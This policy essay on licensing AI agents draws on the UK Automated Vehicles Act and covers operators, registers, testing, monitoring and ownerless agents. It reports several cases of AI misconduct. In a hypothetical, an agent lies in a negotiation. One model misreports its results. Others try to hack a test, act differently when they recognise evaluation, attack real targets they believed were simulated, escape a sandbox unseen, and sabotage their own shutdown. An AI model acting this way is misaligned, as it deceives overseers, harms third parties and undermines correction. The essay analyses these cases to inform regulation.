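The table adapts the Act to AI agents. Entries marked "inference" in the last column are extensions of the Act that neither Stamp nor Interface proposed.

| Part | In the 2024 Act | For AI agents | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised domain | Section 4 | Permitted tasks, tools, accounts and spending | Inference, though Interface asks whether level 5 agents should need authorisation |
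| Developer-side entity | Section 6 | A company that answers for how the agent behaves | Stamp |
| Licensed operator | Sections 12 and 13 | A company that runs the agent and deals with problems | Inference |
| Public register | Sections 10 and 12 | The agent's domain and the companies responsible | Interface suggests registries; the contents are inference |
| Incident reporting | Sections 14 and 38 to 40 | Logs, and reports from operators and others | Interface suggests logs; the duty to report is inference |
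| Independent investigation | Sections 60 and 61 | Inspectors who look for causes | Stamp |
| Offence of unlicensed use | Section 53 | Running an agent with neither human supervision nor a licensed operator | Inference |

A vehicle's domain consists largely of places, roads and weather, but an agent's would have to state what the agent may do and what it may access. Interface's levels are based on questions that would help define this, such as how wide the agent's functions are, who decides when and how it acts, and whether it has full access to the web. A purchasing agent's domain might be to buy listed materials from suppliers in named countries, for up to £50,000 an order, with no power to open accounts or create other agents. Software outside the agent can enforce much of this. For example, a bank can refuse a payment over £50,000, whereas nothing physically stops most cars from leaving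 their domain. These limits do little to control how the agent behaves within them, however. It could negotiate a permitted order dishonestly, and it is uncertain whether any test could predict this.

Where a vehicle has several self-driving features, section 4 requires the authorisation to make it possible to tell which one is engaged at any moment. Agents would need a similar record of whether the agent or a person took each step, because nobody could apply the rest of the scheme without it.

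Choosing the developer-side entity is harder for an agent than for a car, because thousands of products may run on one AI model and the model's developer can't know them all. Interface would often hold everyone who helped to build an agent jointly responsible. This helps victims, who don't have to work out which firm made the mistake, but a regulator that wants a fault corrected needs one company to contact. Under a scheme like the Act's, one company would have to volunteer for each product, and the integrator that sells it seems the natural candidate. The integrator would need the developer's test results and advance notice of changes to the model. It could refuse to build on a model whose developer wouldn't supply them, but that threat is weak if only three or four developers have a good enough model. The developer should therefore owe the regulator its own duty of candour, even when it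 isn't the entity.

The operator would need good repute, money and competence, as under section 12. Competence would mean having people to answer alerts, a way to stop the agent and a plan for half-finished tasks. A household whose agent books restaurants can't do this and shouldn't need a licence. The company that hosts the agent could hold one instead, much as the owner of a private driverless car may have to subscribe to an oversight service. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) similarly argues that anyone who hosts an AI program for others should have to make it reasonably safe for ordinary use.

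Licences can also protect established companies from competitors. Interface reports a related worry that stricter liability could deter smaller firms, but says there is little conclusive evidence. A regulator could reduce the problem by giving a new firm a licence with a low spending limit and raising the limit as the firm builds a record.

A public register would let a supplier that receives an offer from an agent see which company answers for that agent. Section 41 of the Act also requires ministers to make rules designed to ensure that they always have a postal and an electronic address for each entity and operator. A notice counts as issued once somebody at the company could have viewed it, even if nobody has opened it. An agent can make hundreds of deals overnight, so the operator's address should reach someone who can stop the agent at any hour.

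Regulators need a way to learn about incidents. Section 39 requires ministers to have arrangements for identifying incidents, investigating their causes and deciding whether to penalise anyone. Section 40 lets them require police forces and councils to report what they learn. Police don't patrol the places where AI agents work, so the nearest substitutes are probably banks, online marketplaces and other businesses that agents deal with, which may see the harm before the operator does.

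Some of the Act's less noticed powers would suit regulating agents that work across borders. UK ministers can demand information from a company to share with a foreign authority that does a similar job and has asked for it. They can also require a company to make people who work for it available for questioning, even if they have no other connection with Britain. Prosecutors generally can't use the answers against the person who gave them, except in trials for offences such as lying to the regulator. An engineer in California who knows why an agent failed would therefore have less reason to stay quiet.

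Stamp wants the investigators to be independent and criticises the Act for letting ministers set the terms of the inspectors' role. The criticism seems fair. A regulator that authorised an agent has a reason to blame the operator when the agent fails, because otherwise the regulator may have to admit that it should have refused authorisation.

A company would commit the offence if it ran an agent, or let someone else run one, with no person supervising it and no licensed operator overseeing it. If being listed as the supervisor were enough to count as supervision, companies would pay one clerk to supervise 5,000 agents and never apply for a licence. The test in Section 53 is whether an individual is exercising control or is in a position to do so. For an agent, this should mean that the person can see each important step and has time to stop it before it takes effect.

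The Act also exempts vehicles that are used off the road and aren't mainly for carrying people or goods, which seems to cover a driverless sweeper cleaning a public square. A law on agents could similarly keep its offence narrow by exempting agents that can't spend money, make contracts or change other people's records. Two years in prison, the maximum for the vehicle offence, would be hard to justify for a shopkeeper who misunderstood the rules. Civil penalties seem a better starting point, with prosecution for companies that ignore a warning.

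### A purchasing agent that works overnight

Suppose a furniture maker uses an agent to negotiate with suppliers and pay them overnight. The furniture maker holds the operator's licence. The integrator that sells the agent is the developer-side entity, and a large AI developer supplies the underlying model.

At 1:40 a.m. the agent falsely tells a timber merchant that a competitor has offered the same oak for £41,000. The merchant lowers its price from £46,000 to match, and the agent pays. At 2:15 a.m. the agent orders glue from abroad without the required import permit. The system raises an alert because the supplier is new, but nobody reads it until 8:30, by which time the glue has left the warehouse.

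The glue is the simpler case, assuming the permit rule applies whatever the importer knew. A person who placed the same order would have broken the rule, so the order would count as a breach in the same way as a vehicle's traffic infraction. The integrator would normally answer for it, and the regulator could order the integrator to add a permit check for all its customers. But if the breach was wholly caused by the furniture maker switching off a check that its licence required, the regulator would penalise the furniture maker instead.

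The furniture maker is also responsible for the alert that nobody read for more than six hours. A licence could require someone to be on call, but it would be cheaper to make the agent hold any order to a new supplier until the morning. Agents are easier to govern than cars in this respect, because a van that has stopped across a junction needs help at once, while most purchases can wait until people are awake.

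Responsibility for the lie depends on why the agent told it. If the product tends to bluff in negotiations, the integrator should answer for the lie and correct the product. The furniture maker would share the blame if it had told the agent to get the price below £42,000 by any means. If the model's developer had seen the model invent rival offers in tests and kept this from the regulator, it would have broken its duty of candour, but that breach would not make it responsible for the lie.

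A redress notice like the Act's could order the company responsible to repay the £5,000 the merchant lost, and the merchant could recover the money as a civil debt. The merchant may not need this, because English law already allows some claims for misrepresentation without proof of fraud. The scheme would mainly benefit everyone else. If 300 firms use the same product, it has probably bluffed their suppliers too, and no single merchant is likely to discover the pattern.

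If the furniture maker had no licence and nobody else's licence covered the agent, the maker would commit the offence as soon as the agent started work unsupervised, even if the agent negotiated honestly all night.

### Offences that depend on intent

All this applies only if the lie counts as a breach. If lawmakers simply copied the Act, it probably wouldn't, because section 44 assumes that nothing can be proved about state of mind. In English law, fraud by false representation requires dishonesty, knowledge that the statement is or might be untrue, and an intention to gain or to cause a loss, so a false statement is not fraud if no state of mind can be proved.

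Other offences that agents might appear to commit raise the same difficulty, because they depend on what the person intended or knew. A trader who places a large order and then cancels it may be trying to mislead the market, or may have changed their mind. A person who enters a computer system commits the basic British hacking offence only if they know they have no authority to be there. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, warn that agents will be increasingly able to do things that would be illegal if humans did them. A rule copied from section 44 would miss many of the most serious of these acts.

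The gap matters less on the roads, where a lesser offence such as careless driving usually applies regardless of the driver's intent. No general offence of careless negotiating exists in business, so a licensing scheme for AI agents would need another way to deal with deception.

Ayres and Balkin suggest that the law could presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. It could also hold the people who design, maintain and use the program to an objective standard, asking whether they took reasonable care where it would normally ask whether a person acted knowingly or recklessly. Ayres and Balkin also think that nobody should owe a lower duty of care because they used an AI agent instead of a human one.

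They argue that the law considers people's actual states of mind mainly to protect human freedom. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, for example, the US Supreme Court required proof that a man prosecuted for online threats had at least consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would find his messages threatening, partly because a looser rule might make people afraid to speak. AI programs have no such freedom to protect and can't be frightened into silence. This is persuasive about the programs, but a company that runs one might stop it from giving useful information if every false statement brought a penalty. That would be a serious loss for an agent that summarises the news, and a much smaller one for an agent that negotiates over oak.

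The presumption of intent is the weaker of the two ideas, at least for fraud. It would establish that the purchasing agent meant to get a lower price, a foreseeable result of mentioning a rival offer, but not that the agent knew the offer was false. The agent may have confused it with an old quotation or made it up without any sign of planning to deceive. The presumption is also wider than the legal rule that Ayres and Balkin cite in support. That rule treats people as intending results they know are certain or substantially certain, while the presumption also covers foreseeable results that are far from certain.

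The objective standard works better. A regulator could ask whether the integrator tested the product for bluffing, whether the furniture maker gave it reckless instructions, and whether either could check the agent's claims against its records. Ayres and Balkin apply their ideas to defamation and copyright rather than fraud, though the reasoning extends easily to fraud. But if both companies were careful and the agent lied anyway, there would be no breach, and the regulator might have no power to order a correction.

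*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes instead that the law treat some of an AI system's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes, depending on a set of factors, without making the system a legal person. The paper draws on experiments in which agents persisted with goals and developed their own strategies. If the purchasing agent had invented rival offers in 40 negotiations, and only when the price was above its target, that would look much more like intent than a single mistake would. A court with months to study the logs could weigh such evidence, but the method seems too slow for a regulator handling hundreds of small breaches.

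Another possible fix, which is inference and not a published proposal, is to write conduct rules that don't depend on intent. For example, an agent must not state a fact to a supplier that its records don't support, or use a password that nobody issued for the task. Britain's civil rules on market abuse already partly work this way, because they can apply to trading that gives a misleading signal whatever the trader intended. Such rules are quick to apply and would catch the lie about the oak. They would miss subtler deceptions, such as a true statement that leaves out the important part, and would sometimes catch an innocent error. Both faults are tolerable if the usual result is an order to correct the software.

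It would be wrong, though, to convict a company or its managers of fraud under such a rule, because they may not have intended to deceive anyone. Prosecutors can keep that charge for people who use an agent to deceive. Similarly, Ayres and Balkin would treat someone who deliberately prompts a system to defame a public figure as acting with malice. A manager who told the purchasing agent to invent offers would also be acting with intent.

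### Licensing the operator or controlling the model

In 2026 the United States moved towards a different kind of licensing, which concerns whether a developer may release a model. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on AI and security. According to the law firm Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*, officials had until 1 August to develop a way of deciding which models were powerful enough to be "covered frontier models". They also had to set up a voluntary arrangement for the government to see such models 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing.

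Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, forcing the company to withdraw them from public access. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of partners, and a wider launch had to wait for official approval. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together amount to licensing and that the arrangement is voluntary "in name only". The think tank is a critic of the administration, but its conclusion is hard to avoid, since any company considering a refusal had just seen a competitor lose access to its own market.

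The framework was still unpublished in October. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear which models the framework covered and who had access to it. The British Act, by contrast, sets out the grounds for withdrawing a vehicle's authorisation, the register is public and companies can appeal. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to require disclosure and judicial review of any restriction on a model. An operator's licence would need the same protections, because a minister who could refuse licences in secret could use that power to punish companies for their politics.

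Even well-run release control would not cover how each operator runs its agent. Officials who examine a model before release can assess whether it could help someone attack a power grid, but they can't know that a furniture maker will leave its alerts unread or that an integrator will tell the model to drive a hard bargain. If the model then causes trouble in one product, a regulator with power only over release must either withdraw the model from every customer or do nothing. A regulator with power over operators could stop the furniture maker's agent and leave the rest running.

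Release control can also miss what happens before release, such as the internal test during which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The vehicle offence applies on roads and in other public places but not on a private test track. OpenAI had tried to build the equivalent of a private track by cutting its agents off from the internet. Once they got out, a similar offence of running unsupervised agents without a licence could have applied. The company might have pleaded ignorance, but one of its teams had seen warning signs in May.

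*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large developers as companies, whatever they do with particular models. This could cover internal tests without anyone having to decide when a model has been released or whether an agent has reached a public place. But it would not cover the furniture maker, which buys timber but trains no models.

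## Whether an AI agent can be tested well enough to license

A licensing scheme needs a way to tell which systems deserve a licence. The UK Parliament wrote the authorisation rules of the Automated Vehicles Act, which are not yet in force, on the assumption that a regulator can say where a system will act, set a standard for it, and find out whether it meets that standard. This is hard for cars and harder for AI agents, partly because agents can sometimes detect that someone is testing them.

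### How many miles it takes to show that a car is safe

Specifying where a car will drive is fairly easy, because an authorisation can name roads, speeds and weather. Deciding how well it must drive is harder, because nobody has defined the "careful and competent" driver in the Act's safety principles. Testing whether a car meets the standard takes a great deal of driving.

Waymo's study of 56.7 million driverless miles found a large reduction in serious-injury crashes, but deaths are so much rarer than injuries that even this many miles are too few to show whether the cars kill fewer people than human drivers do.

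The United States has slightly more than one road death per 100 million vehicle miles, and Britain has about half as many. If a car's true death rate is *r* per mile, the chance that it covers *m* miles without a death is e^(−*rm*). To be 95% confident that the car's rate is no worse than a human's, a regulator needs a test long enough that a car exactly as deadly as a human driver would have at most a 5% chance of finishing it without a death. That requires *rm* to be about 3, so the car must cover about three times the distance in which human drivers cause one death on average. Any death during the test increases the required distance.

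| Deaths during the trial | Miles needed if humans cause one death per 100 million miles | Miles needed if humans cause one per 200 million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 million | 600 million |
| One | 470 million | 950 million |
| Two | 630 million | 1,260 million |

A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drove 50,000 miles a year would take six years to cover the 300 million miles in the table's first row. Over Waymo's 56.7 million miles, a fleet as deadly as American drivers would have a 57% chance of killing nobody. California requires 50,000 test miles without a safety driver, which is one six-thousandth of 300 million. That much testing can reveal obvious faults but provides almost no evidence about deaths.

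The calculation also assumes that the car and the roads stay the same, although developers update their software all the time. A good average can hide a specific weakness. Waymo's cars drove into closed construction zones in 2026, despite a strong record of avoiding injuries. A regulator therefore has to test particular situations as well as count crashes.

### Whether an agent should be as good as a human

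Describing where an AI agent will act is harder than mapping where a driverless car will drive. A licence can limit a purchasing agent to buying timber, but the agent will still read messages from strangers, which can contain anything. A dishonest supplier could make money by tricking the agent, whereas few people try to trick a driverless car. The agent may also respond differently to the same situation each time, so passing a test once doesn't show that it would pass again.

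Reed and colleagues tentatively suggest that regulators require an agent to perform at least as well as a human would in the same situation. For some work, such as reading medical scans, a regulator could set a minimum score at the human level and raise it as the technology improves. Most work has no agreed measure, so Reed and colleagues suggest that experienced people review an agent's work, as doctors and academics do for their peers.

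This standard has practical advantages. A judge can imagine what a reasonable accountant would have done, but can't do this for an AI model. Comparing the agent with an accountant avoids that problem and sets a level of performance the public already accepts. Reed and colleagues would allow exceptions for scarce services. For example, patients might accept a diagnostic system slightly worse than a specialist if it saved them a long wait.

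They cite the Automated Vehicles Act as a law that already uses their standard, but the Act is stricter. It compares a vehicle with a careful and competent driver rather than with whoever would otherwise be driving. Under the Act's standard, a purchasing agent would have to match a good buyer, not just the clerk who does the job now.

Either version can miss how an agent's mistakes differ from a person's. Reed and colleagues say firms will have to accept the risk of an agent going rogue, as they already do with employees. But a thousand copies of one agent may all go wrong on the same day, which can do far more harm than one bad employee in a thousand. Suppose two banks each wrongly refuse 2% of loan applicants. At one bank, the errors come from many loan officers and fall more or less at random. At the other, they come from an agent that refuses almost every taxi driver. The second bank's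 applicants have a much stronger complaint, even though the error rates are equal.

For some tasks there is no human to compare the agent with. Nobody could answer 40,000 customer emails overnight or agree prices with 300 other agents in a minute. A regulator could compare the agent with the whole process it replaces, such as a slower team with a supervisor. If the agent replaces no existing process, the regulator could set an absolute limit, such as the amount of money the agent may lose before it has to stop. This limit caps the damage but doesn't show whether the agent does its job well.

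### How well agents do real work

Where agents can be compared with humans, recent results show rapid progress but not yet reliable work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional, which is close to the standard that Reed and colleagues suggest. When researchers introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%. This average covers many kinds of work, so it is weak evidence of whether an agent deserves a licence for any one of them.

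In a test resembling peer review, Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, gave models tasks from its own work and graded the results as it would grade an employee's. A score of 100% meant that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, reported in October that the two leading models averaged 65%. They call this a failure because Epoch would have rejected or revised all of that work if a person had submitted it.

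In one of the failures, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. This would worry a regulator, because someone who read only the conclusion might have believed it.

The next round, in November, covered newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six met Epoch's standard for employees. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though the two were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Epoch is only one organisation with a handful of tasks, so its results don't show which model would be better at buying timber, but they suggest that a regulator should test an agent on the job it will do rather than rely on such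 an index.

Models tend to do better on clearly defined tasks than on ones that need judgement. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its tests because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that task in its daily work. A regulator may therefore be able to license agents for some narrow jobs long before the agents can replace the people who do those jobs.

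A model can also get a high score by cheating. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that tests advanced models, once gave a model a hacking test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the systems that ran the test. It did no damage and set off a security alert. AISI treats its count of cheating attempts as a minimum, because its monitor may miss some.

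### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may develop what researchers call "evaluation awareness", the ability to recognise tests, without anyone intending it to. As O'Brien explains in *Evaluation Awareness*, a model that recognises a test may hide what it can do, or may appear safer and more cooperative than it is. A car can recognise a test only if someone designs it to. Volkswagen cheated by fitting diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests. Engineers had written that software, and investigators could find it.

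There is now strong evidence that models suspect they are being tested. In one test in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. OpenAI has also said its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

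A model can suspect a test without behaving differently because of it, and the evidence on behaviour is less complete. AISI found that models sometimes act differently depending on whether someone is monitoring them, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, the safety document published with the model, reports that awareness of being tested shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts from an automated audit, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

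A regulator would need that estimate. If a model becomes only slightly more careful when it suspects a test, the results overstate its safety a little, but if it hides its worst behaviour, a clean result is almost no evidence that it is safe. The 43% itself depends on another model's judgement of what was happening inside Mythos 5.2, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, expects evaluation awareness to become harder to detect as models improve.

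#### Mistaking real people for part of a test

The opposite mistake can be just as dangerous. In July 2026 AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. AISI had allowed internet access, and Anthropic's safeguards for general-release models were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

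Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the exercise in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

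A licensed agent could therefore harm a real supplier after deciding that the supplier was imaginary. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model thought it was in a simulation. This seems right for a licensing authority too, since otherwise almost any failed test could be excused on those grounds.

Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models detected that they were being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). A regulator would have to decide on a licence application before anyone resolved that disagreement.

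AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident. It resumed most testing around the start of October, once it had tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs its tests, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). These precautions protect outsiders, but the more completely testers cut an agent off from the world, the less the test resembles the agent's real work, and the easier it may be for the agent to recognise that it is being tested.

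### Granting a licence despite the doubts

AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides oversight into auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents. If the audit is unreliable, a licence has to depend more on monitoring and investigation, and on how much damage the agent can do.

Restricting an agent to a narrow domain helps most by limiting the damage it can do, because a spending limit that a bank enforces works regardless of how the agent behaved in its tests. Reed and colleagues similarly argue that firms must have technical limits that keep an agent within its expected scope, not just a policy of reviewing its decisions. But an agent can still be dishonest within such limits, and very narrow ones remove much of the reason for using an agent. Limits enforced by software are also less reliable for an agent that is good at hacking, as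 OpenAI's July incident showed.

#### Starting small

A regulator could also license an agent in stages, for example by first limiting a purchasing agent to £500 an order. Evidence from real use is valuable because it comes from the work the licence covers rather than a simulation of it.

Collecting enough test data is easier for agents than for cars. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 10,000 orders go seriously wrong, a regulator would need to see about 30,000 consecutive orders without a serious error. An agent that placed 20 orders a night would take more than four years to reach that total. If 300 firms used the same product at that rate and shared their records, they would reach it in five nights.

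Those five nights would be convincing only if somebody noticed the errors. An order that the agent won by lying would look like a success unless the supplier found out. The regulator would also learn little in five nights about rare events, such as a supplier's bankruptcy or a sudden shortage. Good behaviour with £500 does not guarantee good behaviour with £50,000, when the agent may have more to gain by cheating. The first customers and suppliers would bear the risk while the regulator learned, so a staged permit should include a way to compensate them.

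#### Watching agents at work

Monitoring can catch some of what a test misses. Developers commonly use one AI model to check another's actions and written reasoning and stop it before it does harm. Reed and colleagues think regulators will need real-time access to logs, and possibly the power to suspend a system. They expect that only automated supervision could keep up. Mills has recommended that the FCA develop AI agents to help it supervise firms.

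But monitoring is getting harder just as regulators might come to depend on it. Many of the techniques are new, and AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes their effectiveness and limits as "poorly understood". *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that several properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

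One of these is a model's need to write out its reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any steps, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can't check steps the model doesn't write down. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers also expect written reasoning to become a less useful guide as models grow more capable.

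AISI also had models try to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what software can reach, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without an alert in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of all runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about one run in six. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps. The models were asked to escape, so the test doesn't show how often they would try unprompted. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but a regulator shouldn't treat the lack of an alert as proof that nothing happened.

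Developers often build monitors from their own models, so the company that wants the licence also supplies much of the evidence. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, propose that independent evaluators work inside the developer and check whether its monitors cover every internal use, would catch a rogue agent and can be trusted. Apollo Research has announced a first pilot with OpenAI. Embedded evaluators would see far more than an outside examiner, but they might find it hard to criticise a company that could withdraw their access. A licensing law could solve that problem by giving them a legal right to it.

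#### When the model changes

A licence based on tests of one model is weak evidence about its replacement. In Epoch's October round, Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 65%, and a month later Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. OpenAI's model scored 65% in both rounds, despite an update between them. If the two rounds are comparable, the version number was a poor guide to how much each model had changed. Better performance also doesn't guarantee more reliable test results, since awareness of being tested influenced more of Mythos 5.2's choices than its predecessor's.

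A regulator could require fresh approval whenever the underlying model changes, but let the agent keep operating with lower spending limits until it is approved, so that urgent security fixes wouldn't have to wait. But Epoch graded its results by hand, and few regulators could repeat such work every month for thousands of products. They might have to test a sample, or concentrate on products with access to the most money and data. Repeating the same test would be cheaper, but a developer could train its next model to pass it.

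An agent's behaviour can also change without an update. Reed and colleagues describe "runtime behavioural drift", in which an agent gradually acts differently as its interactions accumulate. A purchasing agent that has dealt with the same suppliers for a year may no longer negotiate as it did when the regulator tested it. Requiring new approval after each update would not catch this drift, so a licence should also expire after a fixed period.

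## Agents with no identifiable company behind them, and companies run by AI

Testing an AI agent, however well, is of little use if the regulator can't find the company running it. Regulators applying the UK's Automated Vehicles Act, much of which is not yet in force, can expect to find the company because a driverless car is a large object in one place, with a number plate. An AI agent has no number plate to trace or body to seize, and its operator can copy it, move it to a data centre abroad, or build it on a model that anyone can download.

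In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a householder who asks an AI assistant to speed up the home internet. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself and consults agents built on other companies' models. Three months later, the FBI tells the householder that the home network has been using a defence contractor's access points without permission. Some of the AI agents involved no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the connection. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was easier to trace because OpenAI had run the agents itself.

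### How an agent loses its operator

An orphan agent is one that keeps running when nobody can find an operator to answer for it. The operator may have dissolved, died or gone into hiding, or may never have existed. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system that earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner's death, and then harms someone.

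A regulator can prepare for an operator's death or collapse by requiring each licensed operator to name a successor, or to set its agents to stop unless somebody renews their permission every month. Neither rule would help with an operator who is hiding, who probably never applied for a licence. Investigators would have to trace that operator through payments and server records. The hardest case is an agent that another agent started without anyone's instruction. Even then, some person or company usually launched the first agent, and the law could treat them as the operator of whatever it started.

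Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone can download and run them. An agent that uses such a model can still have an identifiable company behind it. A furniture maker that runs a downloaded model on its own computers, for example, is still the agent's operator and is as easy to find as any other company. But the developer can't withdraw the model or see how people use it. Users can also remove its safeguards. Arbel and colleagues point out that some have done this with a model that OpenAI released.

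### Registering each agent to a legal person

One solution is to give every agent the equivalent of a number plate. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, call their version the Autonomy Under Law Architecture. They think that existing technical standards can show that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it. Their design would work roughly as follows:

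1. An organisation enters its agent on an independent register as a "legal object" and names at least one person or company that is responsible for it.
2. The organisation attaches legal instruments to the entry, such as contracts or plans. Each pairs ordinary legal text with a rule that software can apply.
3. Before the agent acts, a checkpoint tests the action against those rules and allows it, refuses it or refers it to a human.
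4. If the agent creates a helper or a copy, the copy gets its own entry beneath the original's, with no more authority than the original had.
5. If the responsible person cancels the original's authority, every copy loses its authority too.

The fourth step deals with the agents that vanished in the home internet example. Each copy's acts would still be traceable to a legal person after the copy was gone. The paper develops this most fully for armed forces, where a recall has to reach every member of a swarm. In one fictional exercise, a search and rescue drone loses contact in the mountains. Onboard hardware keeps applying the mission's rules, and the drone's authority ends at limits its commander set before launch.

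The design stops unregistered agents only if other organisations refuse to deal with them, so an unregistered copy can still act wherever nobody checks. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework among its limits and practical testing among its open questions. If the responsible company has dissolved, its entry on the register no longer identifies anyone who can be held responsible, so somebody would have to keep checking that registered companies still exist.

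### A company that humans own and AIs run

Arbel and colleagues would go further and give agents a company of their own, the "algorithmic corporation" or "A-corp". Like any company, it could hold property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. AIs would run it, and its human owners would have to disclose their ownership.

An A-corp would have a secret digital key, which its owners would give to an AI manager. The manager could issue limited passes to other agents. One agent might be allowed to inspect a router's settings but not change them, and another to spend up to $100. A bank or shop would check each pass against a public register in a fraction of a second. Anything an agent did with a valid pass would count as the A-corp's act, even if the agent had misused its authority.

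Under this strict rule, courts don't have to decide which copy did what, but an A-corp could be held answerable for what a thief does with its stolen key. A driver whose number plate is cloned can show that the car was somewhere else, but an A-corp might have no similar way to prove that someone else used its key, and some agents are now very good at breaking into computers. The law would need to let owners report a lost key quickly and stop being answerable for how the thief uses it.

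#### Punishing the AI as well as its owner

Arbel and colleagues call tracing an act to a human "thin" identity, and they think it isn't enough. If a supermarket employee attacks someone, the law can punish the employee, who knew about the plan and could have dropped it. They want the law to put similar pressure on AI agents. This requires "thick" identity, which means picking out an agent with stable goals so that the penalty falls on the right one. They say the agent only has to act in ways that protect its goals, and doesn't have to be conscious or fear anything.

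The A-corp is meant to produce thick identity through financial incentives. An agent needs resources to achieve almost anything, and computing power to run at all. If an A-corp holds those resources, a court can take them away. The AI manager therefore has a reason to avoid fines and to give broad passes only to agents that share its goals. If it chooses badly, those agents will waste the money and the A-corp will fail. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving A-corps to behave like single agents with stable goals, without anyone having to look inside the AI.

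The argument shows why surviving A-corps might be well organised, but not why they would be honest, since an A-corp that cheats without getting caught grows richer and survives. The argument also assumes that the AIs care about the company's future, which nobody has tested because no A-corp exists. Arbel and colleagues cite 2025 experiments in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. But small changes in the wording of the instructions made o3 more or less resistant, so the experiments are a weak basis for predicting how an AI would respond to a fine.

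#### Argentina's bill

Argentina's government wants to try something similar with fewer safeguards. On 29 May 2026 it sent Congress a bill to overhaul the country's companies law, according to Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law* (2026). The bill would let AI agents run a company that had no human shareholders. PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* summarises President Javier Milei's argument that such companies could not exist without limited liability, the rule that owners risk only what they put in. That argument is hard to reconcile with the report in The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) that a human would still be liable for the company's debts.

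The bill would require an automated company to declare itself in its charter and include the word "Automatizada" in its name. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by the three scholars behind the A-corp, calls this "A label, not a leash". The company would answer with its assets for harm its agents caused. But the bill provides for no digital keys, no register to check them against and no disclosure of who really owns the company, so a victim might never learn which company to sue.

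The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that an AI can't go to prison and might therefore behave recklessly. Milei replied in Presidencia de la Nación's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026) that a victim is better off with a company's assets to claim against than with no protection. This is right if the company has assets and the victim can identify it. Milei also suggested that AI-run firms would be more cautious than human ones, because bankruptcy would be like death to them, but he admitted that nobody knows for sure.

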